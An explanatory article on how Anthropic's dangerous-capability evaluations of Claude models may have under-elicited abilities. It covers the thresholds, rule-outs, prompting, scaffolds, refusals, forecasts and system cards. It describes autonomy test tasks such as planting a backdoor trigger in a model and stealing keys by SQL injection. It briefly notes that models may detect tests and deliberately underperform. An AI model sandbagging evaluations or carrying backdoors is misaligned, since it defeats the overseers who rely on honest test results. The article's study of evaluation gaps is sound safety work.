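# Acknowledged under-elicitation in Claude's dangerous capability evaluations

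## What the evaluations measure and how they can fall short

Claude is a series of large language models (programs that generate text and computer code) that the American company Anthropic has released since 2023. Before each release, Anthropic runs dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model could seriously help someone cause a catastrophe. It publishes the results with the model in a report called a system card (a "model card" in 2024). Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. Under-elicitation is testing that does this inadequately, so the model scores lower than it could.

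### What Anthropic tests for

The tests cover weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work, especially autonomous AI research. The exact definitions have changed over the years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which governed the releases from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, sets two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. It reaches the higher one if it can substantially advance a moderately resourced state's weapons program. For AI research, a model reaches the lower threshold if it could do the whole job of a fully remote junior Anthropic researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI systems'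 effective scale. That version sets no formal threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic promised to test for them and keep assessing the risk, partly because the same skills may also help defenders.

The evaluations were different in March 2024. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the model card for Claude 3, describes autonomy tests of a model's ability to gather resources, exploit security holes and survive on a computer network without human help. It also describes a separate warning threshold for cyber skills.

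The tests come in several formats, and Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the weaknesses of each. Question sets are quick to run but only loosely resemble real misuse. Uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with people who do not, resemble it more closely, but they take a long time and need enough participants to give a clear signal. Automated tasks, in which the model acts on its own in a virtual computer, require a lot of engineering. Experts also probe models by hand and read the transcripts, which is less rigorous but can turn up unexpected results.

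### The policy and the safety levels

The Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, is Anthropic's policy on which tests and safeguards its models need. The company adopted it in September 2023 and, as Anthropic (2026) explained when announcing version 3.0, built it from if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Each tier of safeguards is an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The scale is inspired by laboratory biosafety levels and, in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, begins at ASL-1 for systems such as chess-playing bots. ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model until May 2025. ASL-3 adds defenses against persistent attempts at misuse and against thieves who lack a state's resources. ASL-4 would be stricter again, but Anthropic left it largely undefined. GovAI's *Anthropic’s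 RSP v3.0*, an outside summary, notes that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the levels describe only safeguards that already exist, and the company argues its case for future models in periodic Risk Reports. The AI research threshold now depends on whether models could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff or whether AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. METR is an independent nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed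 that catastrophic risk from them was low. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

The Claude releases that matter here are these. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are sizes, from small to large.

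| Date | Release |
| --- | --- |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 (Opus, Sonnet, Haiku) |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; Anthropic activates ASL-3 |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
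| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (selected organizations only); Claude Opus 4.7 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| September–October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

### How a rule-out works

A rule-out is a finding that a model is too weak to need the next tier of safeguards. To reach one, testers pick an ability that any dangerous model would have, build a hard test for it and set a threshold score in advance. If the model scores below the threshold, it does not need the stricter safeguards.

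In the autonomy test for Claude 3, Anthropic gave the model five tasks, including writing a program that spreads itself across undefended machines. The warning line was passing at least half the tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. The model failed at least three of the five, so it stayed below the line. Version 2.2 of the policy has a similar shortcut. Anthropic considers both AI research thresholds ruled out if a model cannot do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours.

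Anthropic deliberately sets the warning line below the capability that would be dangerous. Because of this gap, called the safety margin, a verdict can still be correct when under-elicitation lowers a model's score, provided that better testing would not have raised the result all the way to the dangerous capability. The original policy set the margin at a sixfold buffer in effective compute (a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms) and the effort for elicitation at 1% of compute. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. According to the changelog in its current policy, the science of evaluation was not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer.

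Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic had to show that its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, that the results came from the model and not from flaws in the test, and that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. If it could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. A model could therefore need ASL-3 safeguards even if no one had demonstrated a dangerous ability.

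A high score proves that a model has an ability, but a low score proves that it lacks the ability only if the testers tried hard enough to elicit it. Weak testing errs in a direction convenient for the developer, because the low scores it produces permit release under lighter safeguards.

High scores are also limited evidence, because they show only the ability that a test measures, and no quick test measures the ability to build a weapon. By February 2026, Claude models passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly and easily. This left the company in what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone did not make a strong case that it was high.

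Some recent rule-outs rest on a comparison with a stronger model rather than on the model's own scores. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reasons that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds because it is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests and Opus 5.5 does not reach them. This reasoning is sensible up to a point, but if Opus 5.5 was under-elicited, the conclusion about Sonnet 5.5 is less reliable too. The ranking of models also varies by task. Haiku 5.5, a small model, beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to turn those predictions into new designs.

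### The levers of elicitation

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to get better performance from a model. A tester can put worked examples before the question, or have the model write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% without written reasoning and 88.2% with it, according to the Claude 3 model card. Adding worked examples can lower scores, though. The mid-sized Claude 3 Sonnet solved 43.1% of a set of competition mathematics problems with no worked examples and 40.5% with four. A tester therefore has to try several prompts to find the one that works best. Testers can also omit standard techniques. In the October 2024 entry of its policy log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N, which means generating several answers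 and keeping the best.

Tools make a bigger difference to what a model can attempt. A language model on its own can only produce text, so if it is asked to repair a broken program, it must guess at the fault from the code. With a command line, it can run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model tools, some memory and a loop in which to act. A bad scaffold can make a capable model fail, for example by cutting off a long error message before the line the model needs.

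Refusals can also lower a model's score. Anthropic trains Claude to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines a question about growing a pathogen scores zero on it even if it could have answered correctly. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse. In the biology uplift trial for Claude 3, people who used the model without safeguards were faster and slightly more accurate than people who had only internet search. People who used the version with safeguards showed no change on either measure. Anthropic's policy required testing without such safety training, on the assumption that attackers may find ways around refusals or steal the model.

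Evaluations can also fall short because testers have to limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can read and write. If a task would take a skilled programmer six hours and the model reaches the limit before finishing, the testers record a failure whether it was making no progress or had one step left. This affects long tasks most, and those are the ones that matter for autonomy.

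Repeated attempts also raise scores, sometimes by a lot. Claude 3 Opus scored 61% on the same mathematics problems with one answer per problem, and 73.7% when Anthropic took the most common of 32 answers to each. A more lenient measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Which measure is right depends on the attacker. Pass@k fits someone breaking into a server, who can see at once whether an attempt worked and discard the failures. It fits less well for someone following a laboratory protocol, who may need weeks to find out that a step was wrong and so would find one good answer among many bad ones much less useful.

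The last elicitation method is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Suppose a model knows the chemistry a test requires but formats its answers in a way the automatic grader rejects. A few hundred correctly formatted examples could fix that without making the test unfair. But if those examples also contained the chemistry, the model might pass because the testers had just taught it the subject.

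Most of these methods do little to help when a model recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms. Anthropic's 2026 policy briefly mentions that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

### Why no amount of elicitation is a guarantee

In its May 2024 reflections, Anthropic wrote that techniques such as prompt engineering, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a specific domain make it "impossible to guarantee we are eliciting all the relevant model capabilities". There is always another prompt or round of training to try. Anthropic added that there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. It hoped that later versions of the policy would define sufficient elicitation more precisely.

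The two admissions describe opposite risks. Testers who stop early may miss an ability the model has, while those who never stop may create one it lacked, and the resulting score would then reveal little about the model on sale. Version 2.2 of the policy reduced this problem by no longer requiring Anthropic to find everything a model could do, only what a realistic attacker could get out of it with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. It left a margin for techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. This seems the right target for safety purposes, because if such a group could steal a model and cheaply train the missing skill into it, it hardly matters whether the skill was there before. But someone still has to judge how much testing effort is enough to stand in for that group, and the policy doesn't quantify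 it.

### What later evidence can prove

No test can prove that it was exhaustive, so the best check on a published score is later results, which vary greatly in what they can prove.

The strongest evidence of under-elicitation is the same model scoring higher on the same task. If Anthropic reports that a model failed a hacking challenge, and another team then gets that model to pass it with a better scaffold, the model had the ability and the original test did not elicit it. This holds only if the model and the task are exactly the same. Anthropic often tests snapshots, which are versions of a model saved during training, and the released model may have learned something since. Extra hints or easier grading can also raise a score for reasons unrelated to elicitation.

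Success by the same model on a different task is weaker evidence. If a model does poorly on a company's hacking exercises and criminals later use it in real break-ins, there is good reason to doubt that the exercises captured what matters. But the break-ins don't show that the model would have scored higher on the exercises, because the real targets may have been easier or the criminals may have done the hard parts themselves.

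A newer model's better score is no evidence of what the older model could do, because the improvement may come entirely from the newer model's different training. The result can still be a reason to rerun the older model with the newer tools, but only a higher score on that rerun would be evidence that the original score was too low.

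## What Anthropic admitted about Claude 3 in 2024

Claude 3 Opus was the first model Anthropic put through the full testing process of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company found no sign of catastrophic risk and placed all the Claude 3 models at ASL-2. But in the few pages of the model card that cover these tests, Anthropic conceded several times that its testers may not have seen the best Opus could do. In May 2024 it published a longer evaluation report, with blunter admissions and a forecast of what more elicitation might reveal.

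### The autonomy tests

Anthropic tested Opus for three dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and autonomous replication and adaptation. The testers used a version of Opus that refused fewer requests than the one on sale and could read up to 200,000 tokens at once. They worked in several rounds, starting with versions from earlier in training and ending very close to the final release, and tried to improve their elicitation each time.

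The self-spreading program was one of five tasks in the autonomy test. In another, Opus had to hide a back door in Flask, a popular toolkit for building websites, so that an intruder could enter every site that used it. It had to steal customers' access keys from a mock-up of Anthropic's own service through SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a field that expects ordinary text. It also had to build a copy of that service that would pass on customers' requests and keep their keys. Finally, it had to download an openly available language model and train it to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appeared.

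The testers sometimes gave Opus an easier version of a task, reasoning that a model that failed it would also fail the full version. For the secret-phrase task, they supplied a machine with graphics processors already attached and chose a smaller language model, so Opus would not have to coordinate training across several computers. They also sometimes stopped before the ten attempts allowed per task, such as when Opus kept failing without meaningful progress. Simplifying a task is a cautious choice, but stopping early makes it easier to miss a capability. Even with all ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail every one about a third of the time.

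Opus passed one simplified task, the copycat service, which left out registering a misspelled web address and running the service there. On the secret-phrase task, it got the open model running, built a training set and trained a smaller model on it. It then failed to debug training across several processors and experimented too little with training settings and realistic amounts of data. Anthropic blamed most of the failures on invented facts, poor debugging, simple mistakes and a lack of persistence and creativity.

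Some of these causes are easier to fix than others. METR (2024), in guidelines from the same month, recommended that evaluators begin with some very basic elicitation and then treat the remaining failures differently depending on whether more work would easily fix them. Evaluators can then estimate what moderate effort could achieve without doing all of that work. The model card groups together runs that failed because of a simple mistake and runs that failed because Opus could not work out how to proceed. By METR's standard, only the first kind should count as possible successes.

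Anthropic called Opus "clearly below" the threshold because it had failed at least three of the five tasks. But three passes were enough to cross the threshold, so a model only one pass short would also have failed three tasks. Anthropic did not publish how many tasks Opus fully passed.

### Biology scores below an older model's

For biology, Anthropic set two warning signs, either of which would mean Opus had crossed the threshold. The first was that participants below expert level became more than 25% more accurate on advanced bioweapons questions with the model than with Google alone. The second was that Opus scored 25% higher than Claude 2.1, an earlier model, on either of two question sets, one about harmful biological knowledge and the other about designing viruses. Anthropic did not specify whether 25% meant a relative increase or percentage points. If Claude 2.1 had answered 40% of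 a set correctly, a 25% increase could mean 50% or 65%.

Anthropic described these thresholds as relatively low. If Opus had crossed one, Anthropic would have held discussions with experts and read transcripts extensively. Opus crossed neither. It beat Claude 2.1 on a new multiple-choice set, but by too little to trigger the warning. It did worse than Claude 2.1 on other, experimental tests of biological design, and Anthropic said this suggested that the company might have under-elicited Opus.

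Anthropic again saw a sign of "some under-elicitation" on four general medical and biological question sets that did not count toward the verdict. Opus scored up to about 10% higher than Claude 2.1 on some sets but lower on two of the four.

It is reasonable to infer that something probably went wrong in the testing when a model that is better at almost everything else does worse at biology, but a bad test can produce the same pattern. One of the four sets was PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical research papers. In the model card's ordinary benchmark results, Opus scored 74.9% on it without worked examples, while Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, scored 78.5%. PubMedQA is apparently a poor way to rank models by strength, so a drop there is weak evidence of under-elicitation.

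The drop on biological design matters more, because the virus-design questions were one of the two automated triggers and were probably among the tests on which Opus did worse. If so, Anthropic was ruling out a large improvement using a score it suspected was too low, and that check provided very little evidence. The biology verdict then depended on the multiple-choice set, the trial with people and the judgment of the expert consultants, who agreed that Opus had not met the thresholds.

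### Hacking with and without hints

The cyber tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic sorted its expert-level tests into six classes. Some required Opus to find an advanced flaw in a codebase, and others also required it to write a working attack. To reach the threshold, Opus had to succeed at least once in five attempts in at least two classes. Security experts also had to read the successful transcripts and judge that they showed a professional researcher's intuition.

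Opus scored 30% on one flaw-finding task, which is above one in five. The experts discounted this because Opus had needed substantial hints and because the exercise began at the last difficult step, as if an attacker had already completed the earlier ones. Without hints, Opus made no meaningful progress in any of the tests and tended to try generic attacks. With detailed hints about the structure of an attack, it could often write a script that needed only a few corrections to work. Anthropic concluded that better prompting and fine-tuning might solve some of these failures.

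This seems right for the scripts that nearly worked, since a better scaffold could plausibly supply the last few corrections. It is less convincing for the attempts without hints, where Opus didn't think of the attack and the testers had to suggest it. Better elicitation would therefore probably have made Opus more useful to a skilled hacker, who already has ideas, well before it made Opus a capable hacker on its own.

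Anthropic wrote that its safety results did not comprehensively rule out risk. It believed that with more time and research it could improve elicitation on autonomy and on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added that the thresholds included extra margin for this "known limitation" and that it would keep testing the models as elicitation methods improved.

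### The May 2024 forecast

Anthropic adapted the May evaluation report from one its board of directors had received before the release. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a forum post about the policy's October revision, quotes the main admissions. The company expected that it had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". More fine-tuning, better prompts and better scaffolding could improve Opus "quite substantially". The evaluation teams did not believe Opus had crossed any warning line, but they listed ways it could have done so without their tests detecting it.

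Anthropic had reduced refusals by further training, which it considered inferior to training a helpful-only model from scratch. This might have damaged the model's abilities or made them harder to elicit, in which case some more fine-tuning could produce a large jump in performance. The report also described the prompts and scaffolds as "likely far from optimal", especially for the weapons tests, so outsiders might get substantially more out of Opus than Anthropic had. The model card had suggested a smaller gap between Anthropic's results and what others could achieve.

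The teams then estimated how Opus would perform after three more months of elicitation work with no additional pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. They gave it a roughly 30% chance of crossing the autonomy warning line, a 30% chance of crossing at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance of crossing the cyber lines. Anthropic called these estimates informal and warned that the lines would probably change in the next version of the policy.

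The forecast did not give the chance that Opus would cross at least one line of any kind, but its three estimates of 30%, 30% and 5% put that chance between 30% and 65%. It is 30% if the three outcomes overlap as much as possible and 65% if they never coincide. If they are independent, the chance that Opus crosses none is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 47%, which leaves a 53% chance of at least one crossing.

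The true chance of crossing at least one threshold was probably between 30% and 53%. A better way of removing refusals would help with both weapons questions and hacking, and a better scaffold would help with both hacking and autonomy, so a model that crossed one threshold would be more likely to cross another. Even 30% is high for a model that Anthropic had placed "clearly below" one of these thresholds two months earlier.

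### Should a 30% chance count as crossing?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic posted the company's May reflections on its policy to LessWrong, an online forum (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), and readers discussed the forecast in the comments. One reader, who was not particularly worried about Claude 3 but wanted to know the general rule, asked how high the chance would have to be before Anthropic acted as if the model had already crossed the line. The original policy stressed testing with methods close to the company's best, so that Anthropic would not underestimate what a thief could get out of a stolen model. The reader therefore thought it reasonable to count some of the forecast improvement in the current result, giving less weight to gains further off.

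An Anthropic employee who had contributed to the forecast replied that the company could reasonably continue almost regardless of the probability. The warning tests were easier than the tests for dangerous capabilities and were set below the danger point by a sixfold margin in effective compute. Crossing a warning line would require Anthropic to pause until it had stronger safeguards or a better test that showed the model was still below the danger point. Pausing earlier, on a forecast, would disrupt people's work and other projects when the company could use that time to prepare. If someone found a new elicitation technique that seemed likely to push Opus over a line, the employee expected Anthropic to rerun the tests early.

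The employee also thought readers were placing too much confidence in the 30%. It partly reflected uncertainty about which warning lines Anthropic would write for the next round, and partly a trained forecaster's habit of avoiding very low probabilities. The reader had not realized that the number referred to future lines. The employee added that this was only one contributor's interpretation, and that others might have had the existing lines in mind where those were more stable.

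This second defense is weak for autonomy, because the report said Opus might pass "our current ARA Yellow Line" (a warning line for autonomous replication and adaptation). Anyone who answered that question as written was forecasting the existing test. The defense is stronger for the weapons lines, where the report did not specify the current ones.

The employee's best argument was about incentives. If a forecast above some number forced a pause, forecasters whose honest estimate was 30% would have a reason to write 15%, because the higher number could stop their colleagues' work. Anthropic would then lose a useful warning. The employee saw the estimates as a guide to where more research was needed, and a high estimate is a good reason to work harder on elicitation.

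But the probability matters more than "almost regardless of the probability" suggests. If the teams had put the chance at 95%, the low score would have meant only that they had not finished testing, and a rule-out based on it would be worth very little. An estimate of 30% is weaker evidence, but it still counts against the claim that Anthropic had tested with something close to its best methods. Anthropic could have addressed this without pausing training by spending some of those three months on elicitation before signing off on the model, though this would have delayed the release.

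The original policy also supports the critic. Anthropic had defined an ASL-3 model as one that could do dangerous things immediately or after additional post-training worth less than 1% of its training cost. Post-training included fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and better prompts, using the best techniques the company knew at the time. An ability that Opus would show after a few weeks of ordinary fine-tuning could therefore already count, but the forecast did not separate such abilities from those that depended on techniques nobody had invented yet, which would not count.

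Under the policy, if Anthropic learned that it had under-elicited a model already on sale, and that the model could pass the warning tests, it had to stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the safety margin would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary. The policy also called for new tests every three months, the same period as in the forecast. So Anthropic's staff saw a substantial chance that one more round of work would create a real problem for the business, even if Opus was far from dangerous.

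### How much the margin could absorb

The forecast did not estimate the probability that Opus would get all the way from the warning lines to real danger. Anthropic relied on the sixfold margin to cover that risk, but the margin's main purpose in the original policy was to leave room for a model to improve between tests during training. Anthropic tested only after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and an increase of that size left only a factor of 1.5 to absorb everything else, including poor elicitation.

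This was less of a problem for Opus itself, because Anthropic had finished training it and the whole sixfold margin was available. In a footnote to the October 2024 policy, which Stein-Perlman quoted, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pretraining were worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, three months of improvements are worth a factor of about 1.3, and using up the sixfold margin would take roughly 20 months. The employee's main point therefore holds up fairly well, since three months of ordinary progress would probably have left Opus well short of the danger point even if it had crossed a warning line.

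But the estimate describes progress by teams that already use good methods, and Anthropic believed it had substantially under-elicited Opus. A team that starts behind can adopt techniques others already use, and so gain more in three months than the field does.

Anthropic aimed to set the warning lines six times below the danger point, but it is also unclear whether they were that low. The model card contains no calculation that converts three passes out of five, or a 25% jump over Claude 2.1, into effective compute.

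The autonomy warning line was especially doubtful. Under the original policy, a model would be ASL-3 if it showed early signs of self-replication, defined as a 50% success rate on tasks in the policy's appendix. The warning line for Opus was also set at half the tasks, which came from the same appendix. Stein-Perlman accused Anthropic of relabeling a danger line as a warning line, but withdrew the accusation after discussing it with employees and other readers. One commenter read the policy's 50% as applying to a broad class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and the five tasks as a sample from that class. On this reading, Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, but the commenter thought it might have chosen a bad warning test.

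The reason is that five tasks are a very small sample. A model that would pass 60% of all such tasks is past the danger line on this reading. But if the five tasks are like random draws from the class, that model still has about a 32% chance of passing two or fewer and staying below the warning line. The commenter suggested that the lenient scoring, which required only one success in ten attempts, might have been meant to compensate. It lowers the bar considerably, but how much that amounts to in effective compute is unknown.

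### The internal critics

One team at Anthropic was responsible for looking for such gaps. Evan Hubinger (2024), who leads the team, described it in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* as a second line of defense. Other staff run the evaluations and build the safeguards, and his team reviews their reports and raises possible problems before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic disclosed in its May reflections that the team had written comments on possible under-elicitation to accompany the Opus evaluation report. The board received the comments, and Anthropic summarized them in a report to the US Department of Commerce.

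In October, Anthropic returned to the subject in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which reviewed its first year under the policy. It wrote that the standard techniques missing from some evaluations might have produced "slightly better" performance, and that the models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds. That sounds much milder than the "quite substantially" of May, but the two are compatible because the October remark concerned only a few missing techniques, while the May report covered everything that better fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds might add. Still, it is odd that the October review omitted the May estimate.

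The new policy also stated that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Stein-Perlman did not believe this, citing the May report and the missing techniques. A member of the stress-testing team replied more precisely that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the thresholds were far enough away that better elicitation was still unlikely to push a model past them. Stein-Perlman had already agreed with the second point.

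This is the most defensible form of Anthropic's position in 2024, because Anthropic accepts that the scores were too low and relies only on their distance from the thresholds. The team member probably used "thresholds" to mean the dangerous capabilities themselves, which fits well with the 30% forecasts. The position is harder to reconcile with those forecasts if the word means the warning lines.

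### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, provides some indirect evidence about the forecast. It was stronger than Opus on nearly every benchmark that Anthropic reported in June 2024. On an internal test of repairing and extending real software, it solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Opus. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that it also did better in the areas relevant to catastrophic risk but stayed below every safety threshold. If a stronger model with three more months of work behind it did not cross the thresholds, Opus probably would not have either. But Anthropic had redesigned the tests in the meantime. The autonomy test now measured whether the model could write professional-quality code that passed preset checks, so the result is not a direct test of the May forecast.

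The policy did not require a full evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the model had not reached the fourfold increase in effective compute that triggered one. Anthropic ran a set of safety tests anyway. This was sensible, because otherwise the company would have had to judge a more capable model by the Opus results, which it considered under-elicited.

Refusals again complicated the testing. The testers measured how often the model declined harmful requests on different topics. They then used what Anthropic called "internal research techniques", which it did not describe, to get answers without refusals, and from these they estimated how a helpful-only version would have performed. Anthropic admitted that the estimate might be too low, because a model with safety training may hedge its answers on worrying subjects. Asked for a laboratory temperature, for example, such a model might give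 a wide range and advise consulting an expert. A grader looking for the exact figure would mark that answer wrong, but a count of refusals would miss it.

The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, also tested a nearly final version of the model before release and shared its results with its American counterpart, and METR carried out an initial exploration of the model's autonomy. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release, suggested that the British testers probably had only "maximally shallow access", because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access and had described its methods for avoiding refusals as internal. Testers with so little access could easily miss a dangerous ability that users would later find with more time and newer techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

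The critic inferred all this from what Anthropic left out, so it may be wrong about the access. The concern is still sound, because if the model refuses or hedges, an outside tester with ordinary access records the same low score that Anthropic was trying to correct for, and the outside result adds little to the company's own.

Outsiders published much more about the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. US AISI (2024), the American government's AI Safety Institute, released a technical report on its own pre-release tests of the model's safeguards and its abilities in hacking, software development and AI development. The report included success rates by type of cyber task and the number of messages the model used before submitting an answer. These details help readers judge whether the model lacked the ability to complete a task or stopped too soon.

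## What later system cards say about tools, prompting and model variants

In 2024 Anthropic wrote plainly that it had under-elicited Claude 3 Opus, and its staff estimated what three more months of work might achieve. For each area of danger, its system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 have a short passage headed "Elicitation" or "Environment and elicitation", which lists the tools, prompts and model versions the testers used but contains no admission of a shortfall. Anthropic still admits shortfalls in these cards, but many of the admissions are now in the results of individual tests, where they are narrower and easy to miss.

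### The standard passages

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, discusses elicitation in three passages. In the one on biology, Anthropic reported giving the model "various tools and agentic harnesses" for the automated tests. Testers read failed attempts and wrote new prompts to address the causes. They used a helpful-only model "when available", and best-of-N sampling and extended thinking "in all evaluations". Extended thinking, new with this model, lets Claude reason at length before giving a final answer. Four months earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that some of its tests lacked best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting, and these changes addressed that gap.

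Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out three months later and reuses most of this text. It describes the scenarios as "medium-timeframe" instead of "long timeframe". Anthropic now used extended thinking in "most" evaluations, and the passage no longer mentions best-of-N sampling. Anthropic also added search and research tools for the knowledge tests, and specialized tools for the tests in which the model acts on its own.

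The weaker wording probably matters less than it seems. Anthropic still reported best-of-N results for individual tests, such as the best of five attempts on two virology tasks. On a set of questions about unusual bioengineering, Opus 4's score rose from 0.45 to 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered 0.45 the more faithful figure because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That reason is sound, and readers who disagree can use 0.81, since Anthropic published both figures. The experts who graded Claude 3.7's answers about biological weapons found that extended thinking often did not seem to help.

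The autonomy passage is identical in both cards. Anthropic gave the models tools, and prompts with examples of how to use those tools. It also varied the length of the prompts and context, had the models reflect on their own work, and gave them an external memory.

The cyber passages are more concrete. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 tools for running commands and editing code, and a new terminal tool for managing several sessions at once. The model worked in Kali, an operating system that comes with programs for breaking into computers. The Claude 4 passage describes much the same environment with a longer list of programs, and reports 30 attempts.

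### Prompts written for an older model

The identical autonomy passages are notable because Anthropic apparently did not repeat the whole process for each model on at least one group of tests, its second internal AI research suite. The suite consists partly of scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's own researchers have worked on. Anthropic considers a model that scores below 0.6 too weak to do the job of an entry-level researcher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 0.440. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, even though Opus 4 was better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at most AI research and software engineering.

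Anthropic was still investigating the causes, but it added that the prompts and configuration were "mainly optimized for Claude Sonnet 3.7", which might account for some of the gap. This is as clear an admission of under-elicitation as anything in the Claude 3 model card, although Anthropic did not use the word here. It comes ten pages after the passage about refining prompts by studying failures, which is misleading on its own.

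System cards can also describe a test incorrectly. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it had described a grading change to a benchmark called BenchCAD that it had not yet applied to the published runs. The error is small, but a reader who has only the description cannot detect errors of this kind.

Stale prompts will probably be a recurring problem, because testers develop prompts on the model they have and the next model starts with prompts fitted to its predecessor. This makes new models look closer to old ones than they are, which matters wherever Anthropic judges a new model by comparing it with an older one. For example, the bioengineering questions had no pass mark, and Anthropic took a score on par with Claude 3.7's as weak evidence that a model was below the higher weapons threshold. That evidence would be even weaker if the prompts favored Claude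 3.7.

In the AI research suite, the error was probably too small to change the result. Opus 4's score would have to rise by about 70% to reach 0.6, and prompts that only brought it up to the older model's 0.440 would leave it well short. But Anthropic did not estimate how much the score would rise with better prompts.

### Tools the models had and tools they lacked

LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology. In both cards, Anthropic noted that the models took it without search or bioinformatics tools, although the general passage in the Claude 4 card says that models get search tools for "knowledge-based evaluations". The missing tools mattered little, because Anthropic had already decided with Claude 3.7 that LAB-Bench was too easy to rule anything out. But the general passage can't be relied on for every test it covers.

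It is also hard to tell from a list of tools how much any of them helped. Claude 3.7 failed all four of its challenges in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, and Anthropic called its abilities there "severely limited". Opus 4 solved four of eight challenges, and the Claude 4 card lists Ghidra, a standard reverse engineering tool, among the programs Anthropic supplied. Ghidra may not explain the better result, because Anthropic had also changed the set of challenges. Claude 3.7 may have had Ghidra too, since Anthropic's earlier list of tools gave only examples. Measuring Ghidra's effect would require running the same model with and without it.

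Scaffolds can make a large difference to how well a model hacks. On its own, Claude 3.7 solved none of four challenges that involved moving through a network. With Incalmo, a harness that handles the low-level steps of an attack, it extracted all the target data in two of three larger simulated networks. Anthropic used Incalmo again with Opus 4 but not with Sonnet 4.

Tools were still causing problems in late 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage from the Mythos 5.2 card about an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks. The teams reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributed to "specific product surfaces and tool use" (product surfaces are the apps and other interfaces through which people use a model) and not necessarily to the model's ability. If faulty software slowed the teams down, the exercise understated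 what they could have done with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not estimate the size of this effect in the quoted passage.

### Helpful-only models and snapshots

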